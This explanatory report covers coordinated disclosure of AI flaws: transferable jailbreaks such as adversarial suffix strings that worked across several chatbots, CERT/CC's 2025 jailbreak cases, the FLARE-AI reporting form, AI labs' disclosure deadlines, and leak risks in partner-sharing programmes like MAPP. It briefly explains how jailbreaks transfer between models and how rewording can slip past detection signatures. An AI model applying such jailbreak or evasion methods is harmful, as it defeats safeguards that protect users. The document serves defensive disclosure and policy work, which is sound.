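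The programme lets researchers tell other developers about a jailbreak, which fits well with the severity scale. If a researcher privately sends a jailbreak to five companies and all of them keep it confidential, attackers are no closer to obtaining it, so its discoverability score should not rise. Publishing it before those companies have acted would raise the score and expose their users. The researcher still has to work out which other models are affected and contact each developer separately.

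## FLARE-AI and CERT/CC: one report for many recipients

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others too. Researchers call such a flaw transferable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a well-known example, in which adding a string of characters to a forbidden request could make a model answer it. The researchers generated these strings with software they built using openly available models, but the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

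Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing. According to The New York Times (2023), the researchers printed some of the strings and withheld others to limit misuse. They hoped the companies would block those specific attacks, but said nobody knew how to stop all attacks of this kind.

Three famous companies are easy to contact, but the strings came from openly available models, so products built on those models were probably also at risk, and no reporter could have listed them all. Developers the reporter doesn't think of get no warning, and each developer can fix only its own model.

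Flaws other than jailbreaks can also transfer between systems. The Hacker News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google API Flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how the three companies carried a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Researchers could recover that reasoning from session logs, along with passwords and access keys. Each company had the weakness in its own interface, so a fix at one would not have protected customers of the other two.

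### How CERT/CC runs a case with many developers

CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled disclosures since it opened in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021) analysed records of 46,000 vulnerabilities and of 434,000 emails that passed through it from 1993 onwards.

CERT/CC does not take every case. It considers whether the developer has stopped replying, typically for about two weeks, whether the reporter wants to remain anonymous, whether the damage could be nationwide, and whether the vulnerability affects several developers and would be difficult for one person to coordinate. Most transferable flaws fit that last description.

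From 2020, CERT/CC ran its cases on a website called VINCE, which CISA replaced with VINCE-NT in September 2026. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes the process on VINCE. A reporter filled in a form and received a tracking number. If the coordinators accepted the case, they added the developers they thought were affected, and VINCE notified each one by email. The reporter, developers and coordinators then shared a single discussion page. Each developer marked its status as affected, unaffected or unknown, and could write a statement for the advisory. The page showed the expected publication date, and the coordinators usually circulated a draft advisory before then.

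CERT/CC chose a shared page because it was quicker than relaying messages between the parties. But everyone in a case had the same access, and participants could send private messages only to CERT/CC. Developers who joined late could read all the earlier posts, so if one company described a half-finished fix in the first week, a competitor that joined in the sixth could see it.

The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025 went through this process. CERT/CC recorded these notifications:

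| Developer | Notified | Days before publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Unaffected by one jailbreak, unknown for the other |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown |

The advisory also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but the record has no entry for Microsoft, so readers cannot tell whether anyone notified the company. DeepSeek marked itself as unaffected by a jailbreak that, according to the advisory, worked on its service. The advisory mentions statements from various developers and changes to their services, but the record contains only DeepSeek's statement, so customers could not have learned from the record which services were now safer. CERT/CC cannot force the companies it invites into a case to respond.

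### What CERT/CC learned from AI cases

The Software Engineering Institute began planning a separate team for AI in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team's work, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. She adds that people who do report a flaw often tell a single company and do not check whether other companies' products share it.

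McIlvenny wants AI researchers to learn the security field's methods and change them where necessary. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* gives some support for starting from existing methods. CERT/CC first listed these challenges after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and later recognised many of them in AI systems. But *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper by researchers from companies, universities and Germany's federal cybersecurity office, argues that existing practices do not meet the specific needs of AI security reporting.

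The 2025 jailbreaks provide evidence for both views. CERT/CC's ordinary process reached seven companies that might otherwise have needed seven separate reports. However, its three status labels suit software that either contains a bug or doesn't. A company that had made a jailbreak work less often without stopping it would have had to choose between "affected" and "unaffected".

### Twelve reporting systems and five problems

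FLARE-AI is a website where anyone can prepare one report about an AI flaw for several recipients. It follows *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which called for new reporting and coordination infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues presented the design at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), three to the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, and five to groups that collect AI flaws or incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

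- Researchers struggle to find the right place to report. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about the security coordinators.
- The systems differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme.
- The forms collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53.
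- Reports seldom travel beyond their first recipient, so a reporter has to fill in a new form for each affected company.
- Most systems offer no guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Nine have a way to make a report public, and eight have arrangements for coordinating with other organisations.

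Longpre and colleagues found that eight out of 12 operators had a sharing process, but did not count how often they used it. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether a flaw is already public, although recipients consider this essential for deciding what to handle first.

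The consultation revealed a conflict between the two groups FLARE-AI has to serve. Reporters wanted short forms and said long ones would put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and send it to the right team. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experts came from North America and Europe. The list of experts includes nobody from Microsoft, DeepSeek, Mistral or X, the companies behind four of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 advisory.

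### Submitting a report to FLARE-AI

Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes three companies' chatbots write convincing phishing emails. The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers yes only to the second.

FLARE-AI uses the answers about harm and bad intentions to sort submissions into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The researcher's report describes a vulnerability, so the researcher sees questions about what an attacker would need and want. Someone reporting that a benefits chatbot misleads applicants with poor English would not see those questions, because no attacker is involved. Unlike SP 800-216 and most developers' security programmes, FLARE-AI accepts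 both kinds of report.

The researcher then selects the affected products and describes the problem. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence such as how often an attack worked, and a session identifier that lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. The form also has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Academic researchers had argued for separate ratings because slightly flattering or misleading answers may do little harm to one user but a great deal across millions.

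FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file with labelled fields that other organisations' software can read. It can also convert the answers to the format that CERT/CC or an incident database uses. A standard file saves recipients from copying details by hand, though Longpre and colleagues concede that it may favour large organisations with the staff to connect their systems to it.

At the end, the researcher can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server and send it to anyone, or have FLARE-AI deliver it. The site preselects recipients based on the report, in this case the three developers and perhaps CERT/CC, and the researcher can change the selection.

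These suggestions are only as accurate as the reporter's answers. In the paper's sample report, a researcher extracts part of a model through OpenAI's programming interface. The report says that real-world harm has occurred, but another reporter might reasonably have said it had not, since the researcher found the weakness by testing. FLARE-AI is designed to direct reports of actual harm to incident databases, which exist to inform the public, so a wrong answer could lead it to suggest a public database as a recipient for an unfixed flaw.

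The form also doesn't find affected systems that the researcher has overlooked. If the researcher has tested only three chatbots, the report will name three developers. CERT/CC's staff may know which other companies to ask, so adding CERT/CC as a recipient could reach more of the affected developers.

### Material that is illegal to possess

A reporter who attaches child sexual abuse material to a report as proof may commit an offence, even with good intentions. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this in its reporting process. Google directs such reports to a separate form for illegal content.

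If a reporter answers yes to FLARE-AI's question about this material, the site blocks the normal submission and explains which authorities can receive the evidence. It also shows this guidance when a reporter selects harm to children or a human-rights violation, because child-safety experts pointed out that reporters might describe the same problem that way.

The block prevents FLARE-AI from distributing illegal images to a dozen inboxes, but it also prevents the model's developer from receiving a report through the site. Some of the experts had suggested a workaround in which the reporter would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. FLARE-AI would accept a separate report with no images, prompts or free text, stating only which model was affected and that someone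 had flagged a risk.

That proposal seems better than a complete block. Even a warning without details would prompt the developer to test its safeguards, and a date would help it search its own logs. The developer would still need the specialist body's help to understand exactly what happened.

Some text is dangerous to circulate but not illegal in the way child sexual abuse material is. The opening question covers only that material, so a jailbreak report that includes instructions for making a pathogen would apparently go through the normal form. A careful reporter would remove the instructions before submitting the report and offer them to one qualified recipient.

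### Faster fixes and more places to leak

Each additional recipient can start work sooner but could also leak the report. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2 per cent for one recipient and about 15 per cent for eight. But if a company is left out, its users remain exposed throughout the embargo, and it learns about the flaw at the same time as attackers.

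For models on developers' own servers, the balance favours telling more companies than it would for ordinary software. Curl's fixes are public code, so everyone who distributes curl needs to be ready at about the same time. A change to a hosted model reveals much less to outsiders, so eight companies could repair their models on different days. But a leaked jailbreak report may contain the working prompt, which does more damage than a leak that reveals only the rough location of a bug.

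Reports can leak by accident. In an April 2026 message hosted by Openwall (2026), a coordinator for large software projects wrote that a flood of reports was leading to more accidental embargo breaches, and that developers were turning to public AI services for help with reports that were still secret. Each company that receives a FLARE-AI report has its own staff and tools, which the reporter does not control.

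The paper's design limits some of this exposure by giving developers the full technical details but giving incident databases only public information. Unlike SP 800-216's Federal Coordination Body, FLARE-AI also keeps no central collection of reports for attackers to target. But an appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve past reports and export them in bulk. Somebody would have to store the reports for this to work, which would bring back part of the risk.

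Coordination also requires more than delivering the report. If FLARE-AI had sent the 2025 jailbreaks directly to every developer, X could have received them 33 days earlier, but the companies would have had no shared discussion and no one to settle a publication date. Although the reporter can state a disclosure plan in the form, one company might publish as soon as its fix was ready, while the others were still testing theirs.

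Sending the report to CERT/CC first avoids that problem and saves work, because a coordinator can reject a worthless report once instead of leaving ten developers to each reject it. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, who support CISA's disclosure work, look for existing CVE numbers and old cases before opening a new one. A similar check would help with jailbreaks, since researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could overwhelm recipients.

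A reporter with an urgent flaw might reasonably contact the affected developers and CERT/CC together, and ask the developers not to publish until CERT/CC has proposed a date. For a less urgent flaw, starting with CERT/CC exposes the details to fewer people. FLARE-AI allows both approaches but has no guidance on which to choose.

### Use in practice

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had already found. The sessions revealed confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and uploaded files without explanations, and the team corrected all of these problems. This is decent evidence that the form became easier to use. The paper does not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker assessment or better coordination, and leaves all three to future research.

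FLARE-AI's delivery system was also incomplete when it opened to the public. On 1 July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a working demonstration in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The demonstration delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that notifying a dozen organisations through separate forms can take a day or more. The demonstration could reduce the time spent writing reports, but reporters still had to send most copies themselves. The announcement gave no usage figures and invited readers to submit a first test report.

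CERT/CC is one of the recipients FLARE-AI can reach. Greg Strom, an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, connected the site to VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists review each report sent this way and arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE numbers, though CERT/CC identified the 2025 jailbreaks only by its own case numbers. Strom built the connection before VINCE-NT replaced VINCE, so the route may have changed.

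Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such projects have to cope with a flood of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations. A bill that three House members announced in June 2026 could provide that backing. It would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of those flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, but a central database would lose one of the main protections in their own design unless NIST kept unfixed flaws out of it or guarded them closely.

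## Disclosure deadlines when AI finds the flaws

AI companies also report vulnerabilities, because their models find them in other people's software. They must decide how long the software's maintainers get before the details become public. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities. Its main argument was that someone else's AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw while the details are still secret.

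### The policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new deadlines for vulnerabilities that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to contact a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will give users 30 days to install it, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details. The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

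Suppose Anthropic reports a critical vulnerability on 1 February 2027. If the maintainer releases a patch on 21 February, Anthropic would normally publish the full details on 23 March. If the maintainer never answers, Anthropic would turn to a coordinator on 16 February and publish on 3 March, leaving the coordinator only 15 days to find someone who can fix the flaw.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows several exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who grades a high-severity flaw as medium gains 15 days. The deadlines do not cover findings that no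 person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic has not said which deadline those follow.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck found that ten of Anthropic's reports had gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and that 168 more would reach that point within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of serious flaws, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A shorter deadline will put little pressure on maintainers if they expect Anthropic not to enforce it.

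Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, still gives companies 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a company releases a patch on day 83, Project Zero withholds the details until day 113, but if there is no patch by day 90, it normally publishes them at once. This rewards companies for patching on time, as does Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch.

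OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. The company promises to keep reports private and usually to publish only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer has not acted diligently. Overworked volunteer maintainers may prefer this, but users could wait indefinitely to hear about an unfixed flaw.

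| | Anthropic, from 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a fix | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days | No fixed limit |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days, with 7 more possible | 7 days, with 3 more possible | May publish without consent |
| Full details | Normally 30 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch | Usually when the maintainer agrees |

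### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

In 2017 researchers at RAND, a think tank, studied vulnerabilities that their finders had kept secret and estimated that other people discover about 5.7 per cent of such vulnerabilities within a year, according to CyberScoop. If the risk is the same every day, a yearly chance r of rediscovery means a chance of 1 − (1 − r)^(d/365) within d days. The table applies this formula to RAND's figure and to a rate of 50 per cent a year, assumed for illustration.

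| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 16% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk that someone else will find the flaw before the embargo ends. The reduction is less than one percentage point at RAND's rediscovery rate, but about ten points if the rate is 50 per cent a year.

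RAND's data do not quite fit a constant rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the study's figure for the first 90 days at under 1 per cent. After 14 years, other people had found 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, whereas a constant 5.7 per cent a year would give about 56 per cent. The collection was also small and possibly unusual, and RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often hostile parties found them and kept quiet.

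Nobody appears to have published a yearly rediscovery rate for 2026. The closest figure is from Samba, a program that lets Linux and Windows computers share files. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once, but gives no time period. If the duplicates took a year to arrive, the chance of one within 90 days would be about 10 per cent. If they all arrived within 90 days, it would be 33 per cent. Both figures are far above RAND's, though one project's estimate may not hold for others.

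The risk of rediscovery has to be weighed against the risk of publication, because publishing an unfixed flaw tells every attacker about it. Suppose a flaw is still unfixed and secret on day 30. At the assumed rediscovery rate of 50 per cent a year, someone else has about an 11 per cent chance of finding it in the next 60 days. Publishing it on day 30 makes it certain that others will know. The shorter deadline therefore helps users only if it makes the fix arrive sooner, or if they can protect themselves without one.

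Anthropic expects faster fixes because models can now help write them, and it includes a suggested patch with its reports where possible. The evidence so far is mixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Companies may be working to the deadline, in which case a shorter one would speed them up. Google's Chrome browser team, which has far more staff than most open-source projects, took a median of 36 to 45 days on outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

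Attackers do not yet seem to be moving faster. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's CVE record and the first known attacks had not clearly shortened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, about the same proportion as for vulnerabilities in general. Such counts miss undetected attacks, but they do not suggest that AI-found flaws are unusually urgent as a group.

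### More reports than maintainers can fix

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool, so AI's share of the discoveries is unknown.

Patches lag far behind Anthropic's own reports. In its public ledger, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about 12 per cent of all reports, which left 4,458 without a known patch. If all of those were genuine, other people would find about 60 of them within 90 days even at RAND's old rate, and about 700 at the assumed rate of 50 per cent a year.

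Whether maintainers fix a flaw that Anthropic reports seems to depend partly on how the finding was checked. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers fixed 25 per cent of the reports that an outside security firm had reviewed, but only 5 per cent of those Anthropic sent directly. Maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that reports far fewer flaws. However, bulk reports had low fix rates before language models. From 2019 to 2023, kernel developers fixed 26 per cent of the reports from syzbot, an automated testing tool, within 90 days. The programmes also differ in the severity and age of their reports, so the way reports are checked and sent cannot explain the whole gap in fix rates.

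The ledger also shows a backlog of flaws that no deadline covers. Security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Others had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic says it has held back many more because of limited capacity, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch. The 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. If another model is likely to find a flaw within months, it could do so before the maintainer has been told.

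For each finding, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the finding hasn't changed since it was listed. Outsiders can't verify the listed date this way, because it comes from Anthropic's records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

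### The argument over embargoes

Some maintainers would go further than Anthropic and abandon embargoes on AI-found bugs altogether. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised the idea in April on the public mailing list oss-security. Stanley suggested that if one person's AI model can find a bug, others can too, so there may be little point in keeping it private. Stanley added that public reports would let more people help fix the bugs, which matters when a few security specialists cannot keep up.

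Clemens Lang of Red Hat, in a message hosted by Openwall, described independent groups reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, said that different groups were sending the same kernel bugs within a few days of each other.

Dahlman (2026) objected that whether others will find the same bug depends on how much effort the discovery took. A bug that a small model finds on a home computer is easy for others to find, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing may not be. Dahlman also argued that AI has made bugs easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that dropping the embargo would only interrupt maintainers more often. ROI AI (2026), which uses AI to find bugs, called immediate publication "absurd" because it helps attackers and puts more pressure on maintainers. It had sent about a dozen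 reports to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. That sample is too small to outweigh what the kernel and Samba developers have seen, but it suggests that duplication varies between projects.

In May the Linux kernel project changed its rules so that reporters should normally send AI-found bugs to the relevant maintainers in public. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* explains that reporters should still keep exploit code private, and that the project reserves its private list for urgent, easily exploited flaws that affect many users. The rules therefore treat a bug differently from the code that exploits it, as Hayum treated a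 jailbreak technique differently from its exact prompt.

Willy Tarreau, who wrote the new guidance, thought Torvalds's claim was only "99.9% true". In *Documentation*, a mailing-list discussion of the change, Tarreau wrote that luck and skilled prompting matter a lot, so a person who has worked hard with a tool may have found something that others won't. Another participant objected that publication draws attention to bugs that few people know about. A developer replied that the kernel's security team had received about one duplicate report a day during the previous week. The developer had also found one of the recently published bugs by running a model on a local machine.

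The kernel rule makes sense for bugs that several people find with the same tools in the same week. For a harder bug, a duplicate report would be better evidence that others can find it than the use of AI alone. A project could keep the first report private and publish early if a second one arrives.

Coordinating a patch's release can help even when the bug is no longer secret. Bagnall notes that AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so it matters more that all distributors of the software release the patch at the same time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has written browser exploits from public patches within hours. Stanley eventually decided to keep the existing system but remind colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary.

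### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, no maintainer can patch them in 30 days. Correcting one program would not remove them, and organisations will have to replace the affected algorithms.

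The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued a public warning on 2 December, three days before the statement. The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Defenders at least learned the remedy, which is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards rest on different mathematics, and cryptographers designed them to withstand future quantum computers. An organisation can start moving without knowing how the attacks work. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

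But defenders cannot tell which systems to replace first, and official advice does not settle the matter. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its existing timetable, with a 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The agencies addressed different audiences, so their advice may be consistent, but a bank or a hospital cannot tell which timetable to follow.

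Outsiders also cannot tell whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was "new" and "valid". This confirmation from a second government is useful, but the public still has no evidence to examine.

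Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof could help, but experts would still have to confirm that the theorem stated the right thing. Neither kind of check is possible for the December findings while the details are secret. The companies could have published a hash of their results, as Anthropic does for software flaws. That would have let outsiders confirm later what the companies had found by December, although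 it would not have shown that the weaknesses were real.

Under a 30-day deadline, the maintainer knows when the flaw will be published and normally cannot prevent it. The cryptography statement contains no date, and the companies are deciding what to release in consultation with the government. Google's Project Zero has tried a policy between these two. Since July 2025, it has announced within about a week of reporting a flaw which company received the report, which product is affected and when the 90 days end, but has withheld the technical details (Willis, 2025). Attackers learn little from a product's name, because every large program has bugs. The companies in the cryptography case had a stronger reason to withhold the algorithm's name, because with it attackers and their AI models would know exactly where to search.

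Others could still rediscover the weaknesses. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and both found weaknesses within the same few months. They have not said whether these were the same weaknesses, but if they were, rediscovery has already happened once. Publishing after 30 days would still be reckless if most organisations need years to replace the algorithms. Anthropic's policy on software flaws makes an exception for changes to specifications, but in those cases Anthropic agrees on a timetable with whoever is responsible for the fix. The companies could set a date for reviewing their secrecy without revealing anything about the mathematics, but they have not done so.

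## Sharing details with trusted partners before publication

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, gives selected security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products before Microsoft releases the patches. This lets makers of antivirus and firewall products block attacks while customers are still installing the patches. The risk is that a partner leaks or exploits the details before anyone has a fix. AI developers have begun to share details of flaws with one another and with governments in a similar way, but have published much less about how they do it.

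### Who gets what from MAPP

Microsoft sorts its partners into four tiers, which differ mainly in how long before the monthly patch release they hear about a flaw:

| Tier | Advance notice | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that a law obliges to report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such obligation |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
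| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft's rules are inconsistent about newcomers. One passage starts all of them in Entry, while another starts those without a reporting obligation in Entry+.

Microsoft gives partners technical details and sometimes proof-of-concept code. In return, partners must sign an NDA, tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties, and use the material to build their own protections, which must block attacks, not just detect them. Companies that make attack tools can't join, even if the tools are for authorised testing.

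Ten days after each release, partners send Microsoft feedback on the data. After 30 days, they report which flaws they protected customers against and how well the protections performed. Microsoft can tell from these reports whether a partner is using the programme, but a partner could submit both on time and still leak the data.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of the company Viettel won $100,000 for demonstrating the key flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro.

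teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members of the SharePoint vulnerabilities on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft says the first attempts to exploit them were on 7 July. It released a patch the next day, but ProPublica reports that hackers got around it. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese state, but Beijing denied involvement.

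Nobody has publicly established how the attackers learned of the flaws. In Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative says the "likeliest scenario" is that someone in MAPP used the notices to build the exploits. He bases this on the timing and on the fact that most of the attack traffic came from China.

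The timing suggests a leak, but it also fits other explanations. The flaw was demonstrated in May at the contest run by Childs's employer, so MAPP members were not the only people outside Microsoft who knew about it. The attackers could also have found it independently or, from 8 July, by studying the patch. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but has published no finding. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

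Microsoft has confirmed one earlier leak. In 2012, it removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, from MAPP after finding that the company had broken its NDA (Wee, *MAPP Update Taking Action to Decrease Risk of Information Disclosure*). A leak in 2021 is only suspected. According to Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*, Microsoft feared that partners had tipped off hackers about a critical flaw in its email server around 18 February, 12 days before the patch. The inquiry reportedly focused on at least two Chinese companies, and Microsoft declined to comment.

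MAPP had 81 members at the time of the 2021 case. They receive new details every month, so even a small chance of a leak adds up. If each member independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking each month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent in a month and 62 per cent in a year. That rate is invented, but the calculation illustrates why a permanent channel needs stricter terms than a single embargo with the same number of recipients.

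In July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it sends to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These include China, which had at least a dozen companies in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The affected partners had been receiving information at least 24 hours before a patch. Microsoft stopped sending them proof-of-concept code and said they would get a general written description when the patch came out. Its current rules give them general information six hours before the patch.

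The restriction addresses a conflict that an NDA cannot resolve, because a company whose government demands the details may have to break either the contract or the law. It does not depend on proof that any of these companies leaked. It does not prevent leaks by a dishonest partner in a country without such a law, and it gives the affected companies less time to prepare protection for their own customers.

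### Exploit code, signatures and bare warnings

A developer that warns partners early must decide how much to tell them. The main options are full steps to reproduce the attack, a detection signature (a pattern that identifies the attack in network traffic, files or prompts), and a warning that a flaw exists, without details.

| Shared material | What a defender can do with it | What a thief gains |
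|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction steps | Test products, find the cause and check a fix | A working attack, or most of one |
| Detection signature | Block the attack and search old logs for it | Clues to the flaw, and a way to test whether a changed attack would escape notice |
| Bare warning | Put staff on call, restrict exposed systems and watch them more closely | A hint about where to look |

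How much detail to share depends on the recipient's job. Microsoft repairs SharePoint itself, so a good signature may be enough for a firewall maker in MAPP, although the firewall maker will want exploit code to check that the signature works. When a jailbreak transfers between AI models, each recipient has to reproduce the attack in order to repair its own model. AI developers therefore have a stronger case for sharing full details with one another than Microsoft has for sharing them with security companies.

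Signatures are also weaker for AI, because an attacker can reword a jailbreak. A classifier trained on hundreds of variants would catch more than a fixed phrase, but someone who stole it could test new wordings against it in private until one got through.

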